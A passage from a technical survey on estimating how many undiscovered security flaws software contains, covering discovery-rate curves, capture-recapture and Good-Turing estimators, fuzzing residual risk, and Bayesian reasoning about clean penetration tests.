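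Ozment and Schechter responded with better data from a single system, OpenBSD. ICAT often listed only recent versions as affected, which made flaws look younger than they were. The researchers instead traced each flaw through the project's stored code to the release that introduced it. Of the flaws already present in version 2.3, people reported 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 in the second. A decline this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It was also slow, since half of these reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found.

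Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and only one, a logarithmic model of the slow-decay type, both fitted the data and predicted the next finding acceptably. Its estimated rate fell from one flaw every 20 days to one every 42. They also used it to estimate that people had reported 68% of the old flaws. That percentage is less reliable than the falling rate, because a logarithmic curve never levels off at a total.

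The two sides' data conflict less than their conclusions do. If the rate of finds takes more than seven years to halve, the decline would be very hard to detect in Rescorla's shorter and noisier records. Ozment and Schechter also chose OpenBSD because its developers worked unusually hard to remove flaws, so finds may fall off more slowly in other software.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. In both products, later releases had fewer known flaws per million lines of code, although newly written code was not consistently safer. Part of this decline may only reflect that people have had less time to search the latest releases. A tenth of the OpenBSD flaws went unrepaired for more than 7.3 years.

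### Rediscovery as a check on the total

The rate at which two people find the same flaw gives a rough check on how many flaws there are. If a program has V equally findable flaws and outsiders find K of them in a year, the chance that they find any particular flaw is K/V. If in a year outsiders find 100 flaws and rediscover 5% of those someone else has kept secret, V is about 2,000.

Ozment looked for rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credit several people for the same flaw. He checked public reports and wrote to the finders to find out whether they had worked separately. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders before Microsoft released a fix, usually within about three months. The true share may be higher, since Microsoft may not have credited every later finder.

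Rescorla's combined exponential curve implies that others would find a given flaw about 6% of the time within three months and 22% within a year. Ozment's result is close to the three-month figure, but Ablon and Bogart's rates for secretly held flaws are far lower, at under 1% in 90 days and under 6% in a year. Ozment's cases came from Microsoft products, which attracted a great many searchers, and people who keep flaws secret may prefer ones that others are unlikely to find. Ozment's cases show that rediscovery is not always negligible, but the two sets of rates differ too much to establish how large the stock of flaws is.

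People also find the same flaws because they search in the same places at the same time. Ozment mentions shared tools and newly fashionable targets, such as the graphics libraries in which people published 22 flaws between August and October 2004. *Taking Stock* (2017) reports that more than 60% of rediscoveries for Android and Chrome happened in the first month after the original disclosure. If each flaw had a constant chance of rediscovery, they would be much more spread out. When searches overlap like this, dividing K by the rediscovery rate underestimates the stock.

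### Whether the total is finite

Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that undiscovered flaws are effectively unlimited, so there may be no total to estimate. The argument rests on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Sorting all of a program's possible states into secure and insecure would require determining which states the program can reach, and therefore whether it stops. Real computers have limited memory, unlike Turing's theoretical machine, but Spring calculates that 3.5 gigabytes of memory has so many possible states that their number is more than eight billion digits long, which makes checking them one by one infeasible.

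*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) proves that one program, called the Vulnerability Factory, contains infinitely many distinct flaws under the usual rules for counting them. The proof doesn't show that infinite totals are normal.

Spring's argument rules out a general method of listing every flaw, but it doesn't measure how many flaws ordinary software has. A particular program could still have only a few. Spring also accepts that developers can prove specific properties of specific programs.

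Even a system with infinitely many flaws could produce very few findings. Suppose the easiest flaw has a 1% chance of discovery in each hour of testing, the next has 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on forever. Testers would find at most one flaw every 50 hours on average. An owner deciding whether to pay for another week of testing needs to know this rate more than the total number of flaws. Spring recommends that organisations concentrate on installing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks. This advice is also sensible if the total is finite but takes decades to exhaust.

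### Counting hours instead of days

Most of these studies use calendar time because public records contain no better measure of effort. Suppose testers find one flaw per 50 hours of work, and the stock of flaws is so large that this rate never changes. If they work 500 hours a month in the first year and 250 in the second, their monthly findings fall from ten to five. An analyst who knows only the dates will wrongly conclude that the flaws are running out. Conversely, growing interest in a product can hide real depletion. The fall in reports as bounty programmes age may likewise reflect less testing rather than fewer remaining flaws.

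Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 reported flaws in Mozilla's software, 66 in the Apache web server and 21 in Tomcat, a related server program. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people contributing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. The counts may therefore depend on how actively people work on security, although more reported flaws could equally bring in more people to fix them.

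When nobody has recorded the hours, the difficulty of new findings is another clue to how thoroughly a program has been tested. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) recommended asking who had audited a program, how thoroughly they had done so, and how complex the latest flaws were. His example was Sendmail, a mail server with a long history of flaws. Its recent flaws were complex and far from obvious, which suggests that people had already found most of the easy ones.

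Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson measured effort directly in an intrusion experiment published in 1997, in which students in Sweden attacked a university computer system and recorded their working time. The researchers divided the process into three phases: learning, standard attacks and inventing new attacks. Most of the successful intrusions came during the standard phase. The times between them followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of success in the next hour did not depend on how long the attackers had worked since the last one. Jonsson and Olovsson expected success to become rare again once attackers had used up the standard methods. If so, a plot of total findings against hours would be S-shaped even if the product's popularity never changed.

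A 2022 model also separates different kinds of effort. Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues, in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, tested Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable online shop, in eight sessions of about five hours each. They found 43 flaws and recorded the time for three activities: using the scanner ZAP, using Burp Suite to inspect and alter requests, and exploring the site by hand. In their model, the chance of finding a given remaining flaw in a session is:

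1 − (1 − h)^g, where g = e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here h is the baseline chance for that session, each x is the time spent on one activity, and each β is that activity's effect. The model fitted and predicted the findings better than Alhazmi and Malaiya's logistic model, even after a penalty for its extra constants.

Whether the flaws appear to be running out depends on how effort is measured. The testers found 30 flaws in the first four sessions and 13 in the last four. But the recorded activity time fell even more steeply, from about 33 minutes to about 10, so they found more flaws per recorded minute.

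These times are a poor record of effort, however. They total 43 minutes of roughly 40 hours of work, because the researchers mainly timed the steps that led to a flaw. For manual exploration, they timed themselves retracing the route to a flaw they had already found. Sessions with fewer findings would therefore tend to have less recorded time, which may explain part of the model's success. A fairer test would include the time spent without finding a flaw. Forecasting with the model also requires knowing how much time testers will spend on each activity.

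### The exponential cost of automated testing

Effort is much easier to count when software does the testing. A *fuzzer* runs a program repeatedly on randomly generated or altered inputs and watches for crashes, so the number of inputs measures the effort. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed runs of two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, totalling more than four years of processor time.

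They found that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. On a set of 25 programs with one known flaw each, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding additional flaws in the same time requires exponentially more machines, because each doubling of the number of machines adds at most a roughly constant number of new flaws.

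Böhme and Falk illustrate this with an imaginary case in which Google runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines until a month passes without a new flaw. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. By their rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

The simplest kind of fuzzer chooses each input independently, so the formula for several testers helps explain the result, with inputs in place of testers. If pᵢ is the chance that one input triggers flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is:

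sum over all flaws of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A flaw that one input in a thousand triggers will almost certainly turn up within the first 10,000 inputs, and further inputs only trigger it again. Doubling the number of inputs mainly finds flaws that are about half as likely to be triggered as the last ones found. If flaws are spread evenly across scales of difficulty, each doubling finds the same number of new flaws. The exponential growth in inputs needed to find more flaws therefore corresponds to Anderson's slow-decay curve rather than to exponential exhaustion, in which each doubling eventually finds almost nothing new.

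Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs by the number of machines, as if the machines could share their discoveries instantly. Real machines would lose some time to coordination, so they would take longer than this calculation suggests. Much of the evidence also concerns how much of a program's code the fuzzers reached rather than how many flaws they found.

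When the researchers ran one fuzzer for three months on libxml2, a library for reading structured text files, the amount of code it reached grew faster after an earlier, slower phase, so a forecast from the slower phase would have been too low. The exponential growth in effort applies only to a fuzzer that keeps working in the same way. A fuzzer that generates different inputs has different values of pᵢ, and may quickly trigger a flaw that the old one would need millions of machines to reach.

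## Estimating the flaws that everyone missed

An analyst needs a record of dates or hours to use the curves for declining finds. *Capture-recapture* estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches, without a record of how long either took. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some frogs in a pond, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the frogs in the pond.

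With two security tests, the first tester's findings correspond to the marked frogs. Suppose the first tester finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. The first tester found a share m/n₂ of the second tester's flaws. If that is also the share of all flaws that the first tester found, then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

If two testers each find 20 flaws and have 10 in common, the estimated total is 40. They have found 30 between them, so about 10 remain. If they have only two in common, the estimated total is 200, of which they have found 38.

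When m is small, this formula tends to give too high a total, and when m is zero it gives none at all. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction reduces the first problem:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, gives the example of catching and marking 41 frogs, then catching 62, six of which are already marked. The estimated population is 424 with the simple formula and 377 with Chapman's.

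Both formulas assume that the set of flaws stays the same, so the owner must not repair the first tester's flaws before the second has finished. The testers must also work without seeing each other's results, and someone has to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. False positives inflate the estimate because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to links within a computer-checked proof, shows that if one list is complete and correct but only half the items on the other are real, the estimate is twice the true total.

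The hardest assumption to meet is that all flaws are equally easy to find.

### An estimate from a code review and an automated tool

Finifter and Wagner did not estimate how many flaws their code review and automated tool both missed, but their counts for the nine programs make an estimate possible. The two methods found 71 and 39 flaws, with 19 found by both, for a total of 91 distinct flaws. The simple formula estimates that the programs contained about 146, so about 55 would remain unfound.

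However, 18 of the 19 shared flaws were in one program, the only one with no protection against planted scripts. Analyzing that program separately changes the result completely.

| Flaws counted | Reviewer | Tool | Both | Distinct flaws found | Simple estimate | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine programs | 71 | 39 | 19 | 91 | 146 | 143 |
| The program without script protection | 30 | 21 | 18 | 33 | 35 | 35 |
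| The other eight programs | 41 | 18 | 1 | 58 | 738 | 398 |
| The other eight, without three types of flaw that the tool never found | 27 | 18 | 1 | 44 | 486 | 265 |

The estimate for eight of the programs is five times the estimate for all nine. It would mean one flaw for every 24 lines of code, which is hard to believe. It also depends on a single shared flaw. If there were two, the simple estimate would fall from 738 to 369.

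The overlap was small partly because the tool could not detect some types of flaw. The three types it never found account for 14 of the reviewer's findings in these eight programs. Leaving those out lowers the estimate, as the last row shows, but not to a plausible level. The reviewer also could not find flaws in the framework code, which he had not read. When two methods examine different things, their findings will rarely overlap even if few flaws remain.

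### Which way the estimate errs

The covariance that Littlewood and colleagues used to compare pairs of methods also determines the error here. Let a and b be the two searches' chances of finding a given flaw. If the searches are independent for each given flaw, and there are enough flaws for chance to matter little, then:

estimate ≈ true total × (average of a × average of b) / (average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b)

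The estimate is too low when the covariance is positive and too high when it is negative. The covariance between the code review and the tool seems to have been negative, at least in the eight programs.

Two testers with similar training are more likely to produce an estimate that is too low. In the earlier example, easy and hard flaws had detection probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05. Suppose there are 50 of each. On average, each tester finds about 32 flaws, with 18 in common, so the estimated total is about 58. Together they have found 47, so the owner will expect 11 undiscovered flaws, but there are 53.

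To remedy this, Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta suggested sorting flaws into groups of similar difficulty and making an estimate for each group, in a 1993 study connected with design reviews at Bell Labs. This works only if each group contains some flaws that more than one person found. Nearly nine times out of ten, the two testers in the example would have no hard flaw in common, so they could not estimate the group that matters most.

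### Tests of the method on software inspections

Vander Wiel and Votta used computer simulations because they could not control how hard the flaws in real designs were to find. They found that an estimator usually underestimates the total number of flaws if it assumes they are all equally easy to find. Briand, El Emam and colleagues later tested several estimators on real inspections, in which people read a document and list its defects (*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, 1997).

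The readers were software professionals at a NASA centre, and they read software specifications for systems such as a cash machine and a satellite ground system. The researchers already knew of defects in each document, including 29 in the cash machine specification. They combined the readers' individual lists into every possible group of two, three or more, and compared each group's estimate with the number of known defects.

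The estimates were usually too low, and no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. With three, the best estimator they identified was still typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, the typical error of the estimators that allowed for differences in difficulty was between 5% and 16%, although individual estimates could be much further off. Briand and colleagues recommended one of these, called the jackknife. In its simplest form, for k testers:

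estimated total = distinct flaws found + (flaws with exactly one finder) × (k − 1)/k

This evidence is encouraging for groups of four or more. However, the documents were only about 16 pages long where Briand and colleagues give a length, and every reader could read the whole text, whereas testers can't examine all of a large network.

### Geer's proposal for penetration tests

Geer wanted to know whether flaws in software are sparse or dense. Removing one flaw from a program with six makes a noticeable difference, but removing one from 6,000 does not. He suggested hiring three or more independent penetration testing teams to attack the same target, or three or more firms to scan the same code, and estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap in their findings. He knew of nobody who had applied the method to undiscovered security flaws.

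*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a cheaper version of Geer's proposal, in which a code review team looks for flaws without fixing them and the quality assurance team then searches the same code. It cautions that the result may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies capture-recapture to reports from crowds of paid software testers, but it predicts the number of ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. No published study seems to have carried out Geer's proposal with commissioned penetration tests.

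The ten professionals who attacked the university network worked as individuals, but their results show what such an estimate might look like. With 49 distinct flaws, at least 39 of which had only one finder, the jackknife gives a total of at least 84. Another estimator, by the statistician Anne Chao, compares the flaws with exactly one finder to those with exactly two:

estimated total = distinct flaws found + (k − 1)/k × (flaws with one finder)² / (2 × flaws with two finders)

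At most eight flaws appeared in exactly two reports, so Chao's formula estimates a total of at least 135 flaws. Depending on the formula, the same ten reports suggest that the testers missed at least 35 flaws or at least 86. Both figures suggest that many flaws went unfound, but neither is a reliable count.

Geer also described a method for flaws that the owner repairs as they are found. If two equal searches each remove the same fraction of the flaws present, the drop in the number found gives that fraction. He thought the OpenBSD record suited this method. Reports fell from 58 in the first half of that study to 28 in the second, which would mean that the code started with about 112 flaws, or 58² / (58 − 28), and had 54 left after the first half and 26 after the second. This assumes equal effort in both halves and flaws that are equally easy to find, so it has the same weaknesses as an exponential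 curve.

### The chance that the next search finds something new

What another tester would add is easier to estimate than the total. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method for this kind of problem during their wartime codebreaking. The Good-Turing estimate uses *singletons*, the things that have turned up exactly once:

expected new things in the next search ≈ singletons / number of searches so far

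Any of the ten testers on the university network could have been the last to start, and the flaws that only this tester found would then have been the new ones. The ten testers averaged at least 39/10, or 3.9, such flaws each. An eleventh tester of the same kind would therefore find about seven flaws, almost four of them new. For the ten student teams attacking the fictional bank, the average is 16/10, or 1.6 new flaws out of nearly ten.

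These figures slightly overstate what an eleventh search would add, because they estimate the contribution of the tenth. They also apply only to another tester drawn from the same sort of people who works for the same length of time.

### Species of program behaviour

Automated testing provides far more searches to count. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats a fuzzer like an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is a specimen, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species. A path that only one input has taken is a singleton.

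This gives a result even when the fuzzer has found no flaws. Böhme counts an input that crashes the program as a different species from one that follows the same path without crashing, so the first input to cause a crash would belong to a new species. The probability that the next input belongs to a new species is therefore an upper limit on the probability that it reveals a new flaw of the kind the fuzzer can detect. Böhme calls the probability of revealing such a flaw the residual risk.

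In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, for a week without finding a crash.

| Time | Inputs | Singleton paths | Estimated chance of a new path per input | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 1 in 142,000 | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 1 in 1.3 million | 97.9% |

At AFL's speed, a chance of one in 1.3 million per input meant a new path about every 15 minutes. Testers therefore have to multiply a per-input estimate by the number of inputs an attacker could try.

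The last column, which uses a version of Chao's formula, was less stable. Its estimate of the total was about 6,370 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low.

All these figures estimate what the same fuzzer would find if it kept running. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), they cover an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. They don't cover an attacker who reads the code or uses a fuzzer that generates different inputs.

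### Searches that learn

Good-Turing assumes that each search has the same chance of finding a given thing. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption on purpose. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and generates variations of it, which are more likely to reach the code beyond. The chance of discovering a particular error therefore increases during the run, so earlier inputs are a poor guide to later ones. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this *adaptive bias* in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*.

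For example, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes of the libjpeg-turbo run, and Böhme's method forecast that it would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts for the run were within about one percentage point of the true figure.

Human testers also learn as they work. A tester who gets one password can log in and see pages that were out of reach before, so finding few flaws in the first week may be a poor guide to how many they will find in the second.

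### How reliable the estimates have proved

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, checked such estimates by running fuzzers for 24 hours, then continuing the runs to see how often they found something new. They first turned off the fuzzer's learning to prevent adaptive bias, but Good-Turing's estimates were still far too high on most of the eight programs.

Fuzzers often record pieces of code rather than whole paths, so one input can execute many new pieces at once and inflate the estimated chance of finding something new. In Lee and Böhme's illustration, the hundredth input enters an unexplored part of a program and adds about 1,000 singletons, which are pieces that only one input has reached. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one singleton, which reduced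 the typical error to about a fifth.

New code seldom contains a flaw that the fuzzer can detect, so both Good-Turing and the new method overstated the chance of finding one. On four programs with real crashes, the average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the true chance for Good-Turing, and between 39 and 348 times for the new method. Overstating the chance wastes testing time but does not make a program look safer than it is.

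With learning turned on, one existing estimator was too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs, so an owner who relied on it would greatly underestimate the chance of further discoveries. Another was typically about 70 times too high, and Lee and Böhme's improved version of it about 30 times too high.

Estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach have also performed poorly. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs and saw no sign of coverage levelling off on 31 of the programs. When they tested seven estimators on programs whose true total was unknown, all seven predicted maximums that the fuzzer went on to exceed.

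Chao argued in the 1980s that nobody should expect an exact total from such data. Even a small chance of finding a new species can be divided among any number of very rare species, so the data can support only a lower limit. Likewise, a rate of one new finding per thousand hours of testing could come from one flaw or from a thousand flaws that are each a thousand times harder to find.

More elaborate statistics have not solved the problem. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues fitted six distributions to data from seven programs. The best-fitting distribution estimated totals no more accurately than existing methods. They also report that existing methods often overestimate, whereas the 2023 study found underestimates. The true total is rarely known for real programs, so in *Assessing Reliability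 of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025), Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues proposed testing the estimators on artificial programs built to have a known total.

Spring rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the searches are not independent. The first objection matters less when the fuzzer counts paths, which it can identify automatically, but the lack of independence remains a serious objection.

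### When neither search finds anything

Overlap methods only work if the testers find flaws. If two testers both submit clean reports, n₁, n₂ and m are all zero, and the simple formula becomes zero divided by zero. Chapman's version gives 1 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 0 flaws, and the jackknife and Good-Turing estimates are also zero. All three would be zero however weak the searches were, even if neither tester had done any testing.

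A fuzzer can avoid this by counting paths instead of flaws. Human testers could similarly compare their minor findings, and a large overlap would suggest that they had searched the same areas thoroughly. But the overlap would be weak evidence about serious flaws if those take different skills to find. To interpret two clean reports, the owner needs separate evidence of how likely the testers were to find a serious flaw if one existed. A Bayesian calculation can then combine that evidence with the results.

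## What may be inferred when a test finds nothing

A clean report is evidence that a target has no serious flaw, because testers are more likely to find nothing when no such flaw exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the report should change what the owner believed before the test.

### Bayes' rule for a clean test

Let P be the probability, before the test, that the target has at least one serious flaw, and let d be the chance that the testers find one if so. A flawed target then gets a clean report with probability 1 − d. A sound target always gets one, as long as there are no false positives. After a clean report:

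chance of a serious flaw = P × (1 − d) / [P × (1 − d) + (1 − P)]

The calculation is simpler with odds, because a clean test multiplies the odds of a serious flaw by 1 − d, where d is the probability that the test detects such a flaw if one exists. An owner who starts with an 80% chance of a serious flaw has odds of four to one. If d is 0.3, a clean test lowers the odds to 2.8 to one, or 74%, so the owner should be almost as worried as before. If d is 0.9, the odds fall to 0.4 to one, or 29%.

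| Clean, independent tests | Detection probability 0.3 | Detection probability 0.9 | Detection probability 0.3, but an even chance that any flaw is of a kind no tester can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 74% | 29% | 77% |
| 3 | 58% | 0.4% | 73% |
| 10 | 10% | Almost 0% | 67% |

In the last column, no number of clean tests can bring the chance below 67%. The original 80% is made up of a 40% chance of a visible flaw and a 40% chance of an invisible one. Clean tests can rule out only the visible flaw, which leaves the 40% chance of an invisible flaw against the 20% chance of a sound target, or odds of two to one. Better testers of the same kind would reach this limit sooner but could not go below it. Böhme's example of such a blind spot is a fuzzer that generates an input giving an ordinary user an administrator's powers, but can't detect the problem because the program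 doesn't crash.

The 58% figure for three tests also assumes that the tests are independent. In the earlier example, where only half of all firms teach their testers to look for a particular flaw, clean reports from three randomly chosen firms leave a 58% chance that the flaw is present, but three clean reports from a single randomly chosen firm leave a 68% chance. Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they run a program repeatedly and treat each run as independent. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "seriously misplaced confidence".

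A clean report is stronger evidence that a target doesn't have many flaws than that it has none. If testers have an independent 30% chance of finding each serious flaw, a target with one flaw gets a clean report 70% of the time, but a target with ten flaws does so only 3% of the time. An owner can therefore be fairly sure that a target doesn't have many flaws of the kind the testers look for, while still thinking that it probably has one.

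### Where the prior comes from

The starting probability, or *prior*, may come from earlier tests of the same target, from similar products, or from how the developers worked. Track records usually support only modest priors. Suppose a development team's previous n products all met some standard and the owner knows nothing else. A common Bayesian calculation then puts the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90% after eight successes. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody could tell whether the old ones met the standard.

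A poor prior matters less when the tests are strong. *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) calculates how confidence that a program has no faults should grow as it runs without failing. One hypothetical assessor gives the program a 10% chance of being fault-free at the start, but is certain that any fault would make at least one run in a million fail. Another starts at 50%, but allows for faults that make as few as one run in 100 trillion fail. After a million clean runs, the first assessor is more confident than the second that the program is fault-free.

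However, that assessor may be wrong to be certain about how often faults cause failures, and no test result can correct that certainty, because under Bayes' rule anything with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero. Likewise, an owner who is certain that all software has serious flaws will be just as certain after a thousand clean tests.

### The rule of three

Another approach avoids choosing a prior by asking how high a failure rate could be without making the clean record surprising. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

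n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If nothing goes wrong in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than the limit, fewer than 5% of such series would be clean. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, which would require a prior.

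Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that have not yet occurred. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk of a serious reaction. That is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the clean record alone cannot show that the new one is as safe.

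A Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand gives almost the same limit, 3/(n + 1). But other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give limits from 1.8% down to nearly zero, and a prior based on the old agent's record gives 0.11%. When no events have occurred, the limit depends heavily on the choice of prior because the data are weak.

The rule of three works for failures that occur at random, if the trials resemble later use. It fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with a particular four-byte sequence. About one random file in 4.3 billion begins this way. After ten million random files without a crash, a tester can correctly conclude that random files crash the program less than once in three million attempts. An attacker who knows the sequence can crash the program every time. Such sequences are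 common. Files in many formats begin with a fixed "magic number", and a program may reject any file without it before reaching the code that contains the flaw.

Some real faults almost never cause errors in ordinary use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Engineers might reasonably leave such a fault alone if it only causes random errors, but if it is also a security flaw, an attacker needs to discover it only once.

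### How little failure-free running can show

Even without attackers, very high reliability is almost impossible to demonstrate by testing. Aviation authorities, for example, have asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a period of running without failure can support a claim that a system meets such a requirement.

They assume that failures occur at random with an unknown constant rate λ, so the chance of running for t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀). They start with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely and update it after t₀ clean hours. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives:

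chance of running for another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of another 1,000, a 9% chance of another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of another million. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

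A more favourable prior helps only if it already contains most of the conclusion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to believe, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the software has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the software a 46% chance, so the testing adds only four percentage points.

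Engineers can sometimes design the wider system so that it does not depend on such a strong claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an example from the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main protection software was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it had to act), but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted this weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it.

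### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior requires experts to describe their beliefs about every possible failure rate, which they can rarely do. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result consistent with them.

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a protection system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000, and can say nothing else. Before testing, the worst case is that the system fails on one demand in 2,000 if the expert is right, and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1.05%. One clean demand rules out a system that always fails, so the worst case changes as testing proceeds. After 50 clean demands, Bishop and colleagues put the worst-case chance at 0.057%. Further clean demands can never bring it below 0.05%, or one in 2,000, because the expert gave no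 reason to think the system might be better than that.

The limit disappears if the expert also thinks that the system may have no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out the worst case for someone who states only the probability that the system is fault-free. If a car's software has a 50% prior chance of being fault-free and a fleet of the cars runs for a year without a failure, the chance of another year without a failure, with the same number of cars, is at least 80%. This lower bound falls over longer periods, eventually returning to the original 50%.

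This caution can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered how many failure-free demands would justify a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46. An assessor whose prior makes all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602. One who takes only three probabilities from that prior and assumes the worst about everything else needs 46,861.

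Winkler and colleagues argue against deliberately cautious estimates because an estimate that is cautious for one purpose can be misleading for another. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, but their best estimate was 5.3%. Strigini and Povyakalo make a related point, as do Salako and Muhammad, and both pairs look for a separate worst case for each prediction.

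The same mistake is possible in security testing. If an owner assumes that any flaw in the target would be easy to find, a single clean test will seem almost conclusive, because the assumption implies a high probability of detection. The owner may nevertheless think the assumption is pessimistic.

### Herley's argument

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because someone may find a flaw tomorrow. It follows that no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure.

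Herley mainly discusses advice about what people must do to be secure. The claim that all six-character passwords are insecure could be refuted only by a six-character password known to be secure, and nobody can observe that a password is secure. Herley had used such a password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but on this view that proves nothing, because a break-in could still happen. People can therefore add security rules when new attacks appear, but no observation can justify removing a rule.

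On the Bayesian account, too, a clean test cannot refute the claim that a target has a flaw, but it can still be evidence against it. An observation counts against a claim if it is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Fifteen years without an incident are more likely with a strong password than with a weak one, although the difference may be small if few attackers tried to guess it. In the earlier example, a clean result from one good test lowered the chance of a serious flaw from 80% to 29%, which might well change what the owner does next.

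In two situations, however, the Bayesian calculation leads to Herley's conclusion. First, if no tester can see a certain kind of flaw, a clean result is equally likely with or without it, so the result is no evidence about that flaw. Second, if the owner is certain from the start that the target has a flaw, clean tests can make the flaw seem harder to find but can't reduce that certainty. If the owner initially gives a flawless target any probability above zero, enough independent clean tests can bring that probability close to one, provided that each possible flaw has some chance of being found. Herley's objection is strongest where that condition is doubtful, as it usually is for a large system.

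Herley recommends making claims specific enough to refute. "Someone will guess this password" can't be refuted unless it includes a time limit, such as "within a year." Claims about a security measure also become refutable when they state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference.

### Four claims a clean report might support

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. Readers might take a clean report to support any of four claims, which need very different evidence.

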